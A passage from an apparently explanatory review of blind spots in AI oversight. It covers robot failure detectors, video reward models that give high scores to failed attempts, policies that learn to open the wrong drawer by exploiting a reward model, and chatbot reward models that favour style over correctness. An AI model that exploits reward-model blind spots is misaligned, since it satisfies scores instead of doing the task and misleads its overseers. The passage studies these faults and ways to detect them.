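A detector that learns from failures can do somewhat better. SAFE could learn that lifting any cup is risky if its training data included enough spills. As with the first blind-spot method, the robot would then have to ask for help every time it lifted a cup. SAFE would also need recorded spills, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* warns that recorded failures may not include the ones that new conditions cause. In MIND's cup-stacking test, for example, the best monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, because those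 attempts ended before reaching any state that the monitor had learned.

MIND's list of concepts also resembles the hand-written features of 2018. It covers movements, grasps and stages of a task, but not whether a cup is full. If the policy's activations separated full cups from empty ones, the sparse autoencoder might learn a feature for fullness without labels. But that feature would not be named for fullness, and MIND's monitor uses only named features.

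Without the list, developers could still use the autoencoder by recording contrast pairs of full and empty cups and looking for any sparse feature that differs. If none does, they should try a probe on the original activations, since the autoencoder may have lost the distinction. Both methods still require someone to suspect that the contents matter. Swann and colleagues' procedure relies less on such a suspicion, because a person looks at the scenes that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. An overseer who saw both full and empty cups among these scenes might notice the danger, although a different feature could still distinguish the two cups.

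Another option is to translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. This method needs no fixed list of concepts, but they tested it on language models, not robots. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift at the AI company Anthropic from fully decomposing networks towards monitoring tools, including ones that translate activations into text, though these are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For the two cups, such a tool would produce the same kind of description, perhaps "the gripper is holding a cup". If the descriptions never mentioned what was in the cup, an overseer would have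 reason to test whether the robot can detect the contents.

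## Robot reward models that credit motion instead of results

In one trial, a robot had to pull out a drawer, but its gripper missed the handle and fell to one side, and the drawer stayed shut. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics and for estimating progress, gave the video 5 out of 5. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, then asked the model to describe the video. It described the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box. In another trial the drawer did open, but the model scored that attempt 2 out of 5.

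Gemini was serving as a reward model. A video-based reward model takes the camera images from an attempt and the written instruction, and outputs a score. Some models give one score at the end, while others estimate progress at every moment. Without such a model, a person has to judge every attempt, or an engineer has to write a scoring rule for every task. Developers use the scores to train policies, choose between candidate movements, filter recordings and stop a robot when a task goes wrong. (SAFE, the detector that reads a VLA's last layer, does the last of these jobs.)

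If a reward model has a blind spot and scores some kind of failure as success, any policy trained on it learns to fail in that way, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a policy for a nut-assembly task collected more and more predicted reward without ever completing the task. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), this is the main way general-purpose vision-language models fail as reward models. The paper's specialised model recognised failures more often, but its scores were sometimes too flat or noisy for a policy to learn from.

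Lee and colleagues compared sources of reward on a real robot arm, with 20 test trials for each result.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Lee and colleagues trained their own reward model, RoboReward 8B. Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, which teach a reward model little about failure. To create examples of failure, they kept the videos but changed the instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. When they trained a smaller version without these examples, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

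### From wrong actions to wrong scores

A reward model takes no actions, but the 2018 definition of a blind spot can be adapted to it by replacing "unacceptable action" with "wrongly ordered scores". The model has a blind spot where it scores one attempt at least as high as another that an overseer who knows what happened would rank higher. The two drawer videos are an example. The order of the scores matters more than their values, because adding a point to every score would not change which behaviour training favours.

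### Four kinds of contrast

In most successful recordings, the right motion, the right result and the passing of time occur together, so a high score does not show which of them the reward model relies on. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, to separate them. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras per attempt. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are natural.

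Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task. A program turned these marks into a reference score that rises and falls with the state of the task. The annotators also marked whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. The benchmark groups recordings into four suites, each keeping a familiar cue and changing something people care about.

| Suite | What stays alike | What differs | Example of the bad case |
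|---|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | The robot makes the expected motion | Whether the motion has its effect | The robot wipes the table but the stain remains |
| Constraints | The robot grasps, carries and releases something | Whether the object, place and order are right | A product lands in the wrong basket |
| Persistence | The robot achieves something | Whether the result lasts | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over |
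| Visibility | The attempt itself | Whether the camera shows the decisive part | The camera faces the front of a drawer while the robot puts something inside |

In the first three suites, the good case should get the higher score. In the visibility suite, a reward model without the decisive view should give no judgment or a less certain one.

These pairs are less tightly controlled than the contrast pairs in earlier sections. Except in the visibility suite, the good and bad cases are separate recordings, so they can also differ in speed, lighting or the position of objects. Ranking a pair wrongly therefore shows that the reward model failed to prioritize the important difference, but not that it gave the two videos the same embedding.

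### Finished attempts and lost progress

Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models. Nineteen were specialised for robots, seven were general-purpose vision-language models, and one was a decision model that gives probabilities over fixed answers.

Final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to filter a set of recordings. In the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. The tenth of attempts that Robometer, a specialised model, scored highest were all fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection.

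The models differed much more on 34 failed attempts from the action and constraint suites. Liang and colleagues counted a failure as falsely credited if its final score reached the median score of complete attempts at the same task. The best model, Flora-Rewarder, falsely credited 3% of the failures and GPT-6.1 Sol 6%, while VLAC-Cut falsely credited 50% and VLAC-8B 72%.

The models' scores were less reliable at tracking changes during an attempt. The researchers sampled the videos once per second and looked at the 17,381 steps in which the reference score changed. It dropped in 1,702 of them (9.8%), so a model that always predicted a rise would be right 90% of the time, more often than any of the 27 models tested. The F1 score for drops is more informative. The best result with one camera was 0.366, from GPT-6.1 Sol with the whole video as input. Of the drops it predicted, 74% were real,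 but it found only 24% of the real ones. When it compared two images at a time, it found 36% of the real drops, but two thirds of the drops it predicted were false alarms.

These numbers probably understate what the models can detect, because the test is strict. A score that drops one second late may count as a miss. About half of the falls come from failed attempts, during which the reference program gives provisional credit and then withdraws it. A reward model that never gave that credit has nothing to withdraw, but the test still counts this as a miss.

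Given whole videos, the general-purpose models detected 12% to 39% of the 704 falls that followed a drop or a failed release, but at most 6% of the 54 that followed a placement in the wrong spot. They predicted a fall in 2% to 4% of all steps, so they detected wrong placements at close to the rate of random alarms. A dropped object looks like a setback in almost any task, but a model that does not take the instruction into account would mistake a product in the wrong basket for progress. In one recording of such a misplacement, Claude Opus 5.5's estimate rose to full completion.

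Specialised models did somewhat better on wrong placements, but none detected more than half. They also varied widely in detecting falls in progress when the robot undid something it had achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these falls and RoboReward none. VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model at detecting falls overall with one camera, detected 15%. This comparison is rough because there were only 66 such falls, from seven attempts.

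### A clock with a perfect score

Researchers often test reward models with value-order correlation, which measures how closely the scores rise with time in successful recordings. Liang and colleagues added a control that ignores the video and outputs the fraction of time elapsed. It scored a perfect 1.000, higher than every reward model, although it never detects a fall and gives every finished attempt the same score.

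Elapsed time is a shortcut, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. In successful demonstrations it indicates progress almost as well as the state of the task does, so training or testing on them doesn't expose a model that relies on it. RoboReward had a correlation of 0.81 but the lowest F1 for falls, 0.07, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. The researchers also examined 131 attempts that included a setback or ended incomplete. For 17 of the 27 models, the output followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most of these attempts.

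### What the camera missed and what the model ignored

The visibility suite helps to tell whether a model's error comes from a missing view or from a failure to credit what the view shows. It pairs each of 347 videos that hide something important with a clear view of the same attempt. Liang and colleagues found that the poor view lowered the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls in 24 of 26 models, by up to 0.13.

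But the models also made many errors with a clear view. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.62 with the clear view and 0.56 with the poor one. Most of its errors evidently do not come from a hidden view. With the poor view it fell 0.44 short of a perfect score, and 0.38 of that remained when the camera showed enough for a person to judge, though the strict timing and provisional credit account for some of the 0.38.

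Extra cameras improved five of the specialised models by 0.05 to 0.10 on recordings with three cameras. A poor main view combined with the other two views gave better results than a clear view alone, which suggests that the other cameras captured what the main one missed. However, four of the five models are versions of Robo-Dopamine, which is designed for three different views. In the single-camera test it received the same image three times, so part of the improvement may come from restoring its normal input.

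Using three cameras raised GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls from 0.35 to 0.51 on 205 clips. The model's average over rises and falls improved almost as much on clips where every camera showed enough on its own. Several angles therefore seem to help the model interpret what is visible as well as show it what is hidden.

The reward models had no way to report that the decisive view was missing. The instructions for comparing two images required them to answer with a rise or a fall and stated that they could not abstain. On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models predicted a rise in 55% to 99% of the steps. When given the whole video, the same models gave nearly constant scores, which may be as close to "cannot tell" as that format allows. The test is worth repeating with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer.

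### How a policy learns to open the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested what a policy would learn from a reward model's mistakes, which a benchmark does not show. They trained policies for simulated robots using rewards from Robometer, which they kept fixed. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, had trained that reward model on a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including failed attempts.

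The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. If it pulled the upper drawer further out instead, Luo and colleagues counted a wrong-object failure. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's exact record of how far the middle drawer had opened. They ran the trained policies on a real robot, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

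| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| True completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Robometer training raised the success rate in simulation by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in these failures. Robometer's overall accuracy would also have hidden the problem, because wrong-object failures are a minority of all failures. Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but higher than a wrong-object failure only 54% of the time.

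The cause lies in how training shifts probability between outcomes. Suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy then satisfies

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures (opening the wrong drawer) 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. If, for illustration, β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score of its kind, the formula raises successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures, which achieve nothing, drop from 69% to 47%.

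The definition has to be read more broadly to cover this result, because Robometer did score successes slightly above wrong-object failures, and an overseer would not reverse that order. The harm came from the large gap in scores between two kinds of failure. An overseer might consider opening the wrong drawer no better than opening none, and much worse if the robot were handling medicines. A test for blind spots therefore has to compare failures with each other as well as with successes.

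The cameras showed both drawers, so a missing view did not cause the problem. Luo and colleagues rescored the same images with an instruction that named the upper drawer, and Robometer still gave higher scores to the attempts that opened the middle one. With an unrelated instruction, all its scores dropped sharply. The scores apparently depend on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction names.

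### Predicting and repairing the damage

The formula depends only on how the reward model scores the initial policy's attempts, so developers can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues tested it on a task where the robot had to stack a red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to cubes from one position than from the other. The researchers predicted that training would favour a decoy of nearly the same red only if it stood in the higher-scoring position. Stacks with the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in two others.

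The rule held in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, while one training run takes 5,040. Someone has to label the wrong-object failures among those attempts, though.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no such labels. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, re-rendered the images and gave them to Robometer. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Policies trained on the new scores opened the right drawer in 31% of simulated attempts and failed with the wrong one in 16%, about the same as with the true completion reward. On the real robot, the figures were 18% and 11%.

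The repair removes the misleading evidence without changing Robometer. It probably has a drawback that doesn't show up in the drawer task. If a robot knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new images would show the glass standing, so the reward could not penalise the accident. A household robot trained with this repair would need a separate check for damage.

### Unsafe behaviour that looks like progress

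*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes, among other problems, how reward models can give a robot credit despite damage it causes on the way to a goal. In one recording, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid struck the bowl, but all three reward models tested gave high scores. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside the plate, and two of the models kept raising their scores.

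A broader test used RoboArena, a project in which people run several policies on the same task and score the results from 0 to 100. For picking up and placing objects, the reward models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as people did. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, they matched people on only 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Agreement fell as the quality of an attempt depended less on where objects ended up and more on how the robot moved them.

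Tian and colleagues attribute this problem to a shortage of recorded failures. To test this, they gave a reward model based on GPT-5 examples of bad behaviour before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of the failure improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. But the descriptions came from people's comments on the same tasks, so the experiment does not show that examples of known failures help with new ones.

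One objection is that cameras don't record force, touch or heat. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these attempts accurately without such signals. Their reply is convincing for the lid and the nuts, which are easy to see, but it doesn't apply to the robot with the overheated wax, because a person watching only the colour video would also misjudge the danger.

### Distinctions that someone chose in advance

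Like a probe, RRM-Bench-1K can only test for blind spots that people already suspect. A robot that wipes away the stain but scratches the table would count as a full success unless the task's rules mentioned scratches. The check in *CriticHack* has the same limit.

RoboArena's evaluators give short written reasons for preferring one attempt to another, and they can mention problems they weren't asked about, such as an unstable grasp or unsafe contact. Researchers could lengthen the list by building new suites from the reasons that recur.

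An overseer could also compare two reward models, much as Tong and colleagues compared CLIP with DINOv2, and look for attempts that the models rank in opposite orders. When the product landed in the wrong basket, VLAC-Cut's score ended near zero while Claude Opus 5.5's rose to full completion. An overseer could have used that disagreement to find the recording without any labels. Comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Luna would have been less useful, because both scores kept rising.

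## Reward models trained on human choices, and what the raters themselves miss

Chatbot developers usually train a reward model on people's choices. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer raters pick. The model can have a blind spot because its encoder maps two answers that raters would tell apart to the same embedding. It can also inherit a blind spot from the raters, because their choices don't reflect differences they overlook.

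### Learning from pairwise choices

The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being picked by the rater. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points raises it to 90%. The loss for one choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater picked, and training lowers the average loss.

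Suppose that answer A states the right dose of a medicine and answer B a wrong one, and that the encoder gives both answers the same embedding. Their scores are then equal, the prediction is stuck at 0.5, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, whichever answer the rater picks. If raters pick A 90% of the time, a model that predicted 0.9 would have an average loss of

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325.

The difference, 0.368, is the cost of the merge, and no change to the layer that computes the score can remove it.

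This suggests a search that needs no list of features. Developers keep some pairs out of training, collect several choices on each, and look for pairs on which the raters agree but the reward model is nearly indifferent. These pairs are candidate blind spots. Even ten choices per pair leave some false candidates. If ten raters choose at random, at least nine of them will pick the same answer in about 2% of pairs, so 10,000 pairs with no real difference would produce about 215 candidates. Asking ten new raters about those 215, and keeping a pair only if at least nine of them pick the same answer as the first group, would leave two or three.

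The search should also include pairs where the model clearly prefers the answer that raters reject. If the model gave the right dose a probability of 10%, its average loss on that pair would be 2.08, three times the loss from indifference.

Different embeddings can get the same score, because the scoring layer may ignore a difference or weight two differences so that they cancel out. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this layer is typically a single linear layer. A linear probe can therefore check whether the encoder has kept the distinction.

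### Style against substance

RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2025, tests language reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers. *RightDiff* (2026) gives its size as 129 chat, 529 mathematics, 228 code and 441 safety questions, and describes how its makers inserted errors into answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains how the benchmark separates correctness from style. A language model rewrites each right and wrong answer to produce three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the Easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

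A simple calculation shows why all three are useful. Suppose that a reward model may give 1 point for correctness, 1 point for the more elaborate style, or both. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these probabilities of preferring the right answer:

| What earns a point | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Style only | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Both | 88% | 73% | 50% |

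*SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models have near-random accuracy on the Hard comparisons. One would expect this from a model that detects many of the errors but weights style about as heavily. A model that favoured style and missed the errors completely would do worse than chance. The Normal comparisons are the better test for a merge, because style cannot obscure the difference there. Real errors vary in how obvious they are, so the table is only a guide.

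Length and formatting are the best-known distractions, but there are many others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, and words shared with the question. JudgeBiasBench, one of the benchmarks used in *BiasReducer* (2026), has separate pairs for features such as an authoritative or assertive tone, flattery and sentiment. Reward models may also favour the writing style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that this accounts, on average, for about 1% of the variance in how reward models rank answers, but for 4% to 16% in individual cases.

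*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers stop a reward model from favouring one superficial feature, training shifts towards other features that also correlate with quality. For example, a chatbot that is no longer rewarded for long answers may start to sound more confident instead.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches preference data for features that predict which answer wins, without being told which features to look for. In RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, it found length, formatting and apologetic refusals. The program examined the benchmark's data and not a reward model, so the results show which shortcuts a model could learn but not which ones a model uses. This kind of search also finds only features that predict the raters' choices, so it would miss an error that raters seldom notice, such as a wrong dose.

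### Factoring the embedding

Yang and colleagues try to remove superficial features without listing them. Their method, CausalRM, changes the last part of the reward model:

1. The encoder turns the question and answer into an embedding.
2. A small network splits the embedding into two vectors. One is meant to hold what makes an answer good, and the other is meant to hold everything else, such as length.
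3. The scoring layer receives only the first vector.
4. A second scoring layer tries to predict the raters' choices from the other vector, and the encoder is trained to make it fail.
5. A decoder has to reconstruct the original embedding from the two vectors together, which discourages the network from simply discarding information. A further penalty limits how much information each vector carries.

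To test the method on a known shortcut, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The table compares CausalRM with a standard reward model trained on the same data.

| Measure | Standard | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted, unfamiliar mathematics datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
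| Choices predicted, unfamiliar dialogue datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Choices predicted, familiar dialogue data with the added phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Final answers correct after training a policy, unfamiliar mathematics | 83.1% | 89.6% |

The phrase lowered the standard model's result by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. CausalRM's average score also hardly changed with the length of a mathematical answer, whereas the other reward models tended to score longer answers lower.

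It is not obvious why the method ignores the phrase. In the altered training data, a rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right 80% of the time. That is more accurate than the standard reward model is on ordinary dialogue. Step 4 pushes predictive information out of the second vector, and the preference loss favors keeping it in the first. Nothing in the training objective identifies the phrase as irrelevant. The results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that the method will put another shortcut in the second vector.

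Factoring also cannot restore a distinction that the encoder has dropped, because both vectors come from the same embedding.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, took the opposite approach and added features. They gave ten language models four extra numbers for each answer: its length, whether it was a refusal, a toxicity score, and its similarity to the question. On a dataset of choices about helpful and harmless answers, the AUROC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. All four numbers come from text the models had already received, which suggests that they had not made full use of it. But a model that predicts the raters' choices better does not necessarily judge the answers better. If raters favour long answers, adding length will improve the prediction and strengthen the bias.

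### Does the network contain more than its score?

A reward model compresses its embedding, a long vector, into one number, so the embedding can contain distinctions that the score does not reflect. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) makes this argument and uses both the vectors and the score to train a chatbot. Similarly, a robot policy can fail to use information that a probe can read from its last layer.

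There is less direct evidence for specific blind spots. The most useful experiment would take RM-Bench pairs whose two answers a reward model scores about equally, train a linear probe on other pairs, and test whether the probe can identify the right answer. If it can, the fault is in the scoring layer.

Such a probe might not detect kinds of error it wasn't trained on. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reviews work on probes for truthfulness in language models. The probes worked across similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but failed when the tasks were very different. A probe trained on faulty code may therefore miss a wrong dose even if the embedding contains information about the error.

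### Robot rewards with a missing feature

Many robot reward functions are weighted sums of named features, such as the height of a cup above the table or its distance from a person. The robot learns the weights from people's demonstrations, corrections or choices. Representation misalignment means the features leave out something the user cares about. If distance to a laptop is not a feature, a path over the laptop and a path around it can have the same reward.

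Andreea Bobu and co-authors have worked on this problem since at least 2018. They first studied how a robot can detect when none of its features explains a person's correction, and later how a person can teach it a missing feature.

A related problem arises when the feature is on the list but the demonstrations contain little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was busy with the cup.

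In their model, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …),

where φ is the value of a feature, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how much attention the person paid to it. Only the product βθ affects the demonstrations. If it is close to zero, the data fit a person who doesn't care about laptops as well as they fit a person who cares but wasn't attending.

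To find these features, Merker and colleagues' method, ASQ, measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares the result with simulated demonstrations in which the person either optimised the feature or ignored it. It then selects the set of ignored features that best explains the measurements. The robot names them in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives more weight to the features it asked about.

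In simulations that began with ten demonstrations and added up to five more, ASQ generally recovered the person's preferences faster than asking about random features did. A language model filtered out irrelevant features, such as the distance to a fork.

The researchers also tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either gave no guidance, showed the path it currently preferred, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers then used the learned reward to choose paths, which they scored from 0 to 1. Naming the feature improved the score by 0.021, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

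Much of this small benefit came from the weighting. Without it, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. But the weighting is justified only if the robot has information about what the person was attending to, which it gets by asking. People did not find the named feature less demanding to work with or prefer it overall. Five favoured it, five favoured seeing the robot's path, and two favoured no guidance.

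The robot in this study always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether ASQ can detect neglected features in real people's demonstrations. The method also needs the list of candidate features in advance, so the robot can ask about the laptop only if distance to the laptop is on the list.

### Editing the features in words

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method that can extend the list. A person watches the robot and says what is wrong, for instance "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a language model then makes up to three kinds of edit. It can add a feature for the distance to the laptop and write the code that computes it, generalise that feature to all electronic devices, and remove a feature that no longer matters, such as the distance to a bowl.

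The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in a simulated grid where a robot had to avoid hot appliances or dangerous ground. Scores range from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best.

| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature | All three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
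| One request to a language model for a new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In one study, 12 people each typed five corrections in a row to a simulated robot arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher on task performance, understanding their intent, and avoiding unintended consequences than the method that only adds features. The only significant difference between their ratings of FLEX and of the method that starts from a long list was on understanding their intent.

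FLEX can work from an incomplete list of features, but it needs a description of the scene from which to build new ones. That description has to include which objects are present, where they are, and enough about them to recognise a phone as an electronic device. If the camera or its encoder does not distinguish a full cup from an empty one, the language model can name the missing feature, but its code lacks the data to compute it.

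The person also has to notice the problem before they can correct it. In the study, people saw the robot's path next to the ideal path, which made the difference hard to overlook. A user at home has no ideal path for comparison, so they might not notice how close the cup passes to the laptop.

### Differences that raters overlook

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyses what happens to a reward model when raters overlook things. Let Δ be the difference in value between two answers that a rater would find after careful thought. The probability that the rater actually picks A is modelled as

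P(A chosen) = σ(η + βΔ).

Here β describes how much attention the rater pays to the difference, and η is a default preference unrelated to that difference, such as favoring the first or longer answer.

Suppose Δ is 2.2 for the two medicine doses and η is zero. With full attention (β = 1), raters pick the right dose 90% of the time. If β is 0.1, they pick it 55% of the time, and if β is 0, 50%. A comparison can therefore be close to 50–50 because the answers are about equally good or because the difference is hidden. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing points out that the hidden differences are often the ones that matter for safety, such as a fluent answer that is subtly misleading.

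Collecting more choices helps only if raters pay some attention. To decide which answer is better with at most a 5% risk of error, Xing's bound requires at least

4 × 0.9² / (βΔ)²

independent choices. For the two doses, this is about 67 choices when β is 0.1 and about 6,700 when β is 0.01. When β is 0, no number is enough. Even these figures assume that η and β are known. If they are not, the choices alone cannot separate attention, value and default preference, which is the same ambiguity that the robot faced with the laptop.

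Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In an example from Xing, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. They prefer B to C 88% of the time, because the fault in C is easy to spot next to B. But a reward model can give each answer only one score, and the scores that best fit these choices put B above A, because B's large lead over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

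In this example, the three choice rates don't fit any set of scores. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). This supports the idea that one score per model loses information, but it does not show that inattention caused the inconsistency. Combining votes from people with different tastes, or on different questions, can also cause it. The result weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side.

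Response times may add information about how much two options differ. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference, while their response times contained a little. Response times might therefore help identify differences that raters find hard to judge. They are less likely to help with differences that raters never notice, because a rater who overlooks a wrong dose may take just as long as one who compares two equally good answers.

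Xing shows that if raters pay equal attention to every pair but consistently prefer some format, a Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices exactly, with that preference built into its scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an analysis of crowdsourced votes in which length was a dominant style factor. A reward model that favours long answers may therefore have learned exactly what its raters preferred. It fails on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench because they test whether it prefers the correct answer, and retraining it on more choices of the same kind would not help.

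The search for agreed pairs has the same limit. If raters overlook the wrong dose, they split evenly, and the reward model's lowest possible loss is 0.693. A model that gives both doses the same score achieves that loss, so the pair never becomes a candidate. Training can even push a model to score the two doses equally when its encoder represents the distinction well, because any difference in score would increase the loss.

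### Inferring what a decision maker cannot see

If raters have blind spots of their own, finding them from the raters' behaviour would be useful. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for this, the Generative Error Model (GEM), which applies to both people and machines. An observer watches someone make mistakes and infers which features that person cannot see and how many of the mistakes are just slips.

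GEM assumes that each decision comes about in three steps:

1. The decision maker sees the situation without certain features, which are the same every time.
2. The decision maker fills in a value for each missing feature, for example by treating every object as green.
3. With probability 1 − η, the decision maker takes the best action for this imagined situation. Otherwise, the action is random. (Here η is the rate of slips, not Xing's default preference.)

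The observer knows all the features and the best action in every situation. Bayes' rule then gives a probability to each combination of missing features and slip rate.

The method can separate the two causes because a missing feature produces a pattern of errors. Suppose someone should approach green objects and avoid red ones, but approaches 9 out of 10 of each. One explanation is that the person cannot see colour, treats everything as green and acts at random 10% of the time. Another is that the person sees colour but acts at random 40% of the time. If a random action is equally likely to be an approach or an avoidance, the first explanation makes these data about 90,000 times more probable than the second, because slips alone would tend to cause as many errors with green objects as with red ones.

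Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested GEM on an agent in a 10-by-10 grid that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not observe colour. They made 10% of the agent's actions random. After 100 observations, GEM assigned a 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent could see both distances to the object but not its colour. It also inferred that the agent was probably treating objects as green.

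GEM estimated the slip rate badly, giving 40% as the most likely value instead of 10%. Including the slip rate was still worthwhile, because when the researchers raised the share of random actions to 30%, a version that assumed a rate of 1% inferred blind spots that didn't exist from the extra mistakes.

In the second test, people in a mock kitchen studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes and then prepared 25 dishes from memory, with a one-minute reminder after every five. The salt and sugar looked the same and had no labels. About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors. People confused salt with sugar in 7% of actions and made other mistakes, such as forgetting an ingredient, in 17%.

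To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers allowed only the contents of the 14 ingredient locations to be invisible, and at most three of them at once. That leaves 470 possible combinations, so a random guess is right 0.2% of the time. GEM identified the exact combination, the salt and sugar locations, about 30% of the time. It therefore missed in most cases, even though the researchers had supplied a short list that contained the right answer. GEM also inferred that people most often mistook the salt for sugar.

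### The model's blind spot or the rater's?

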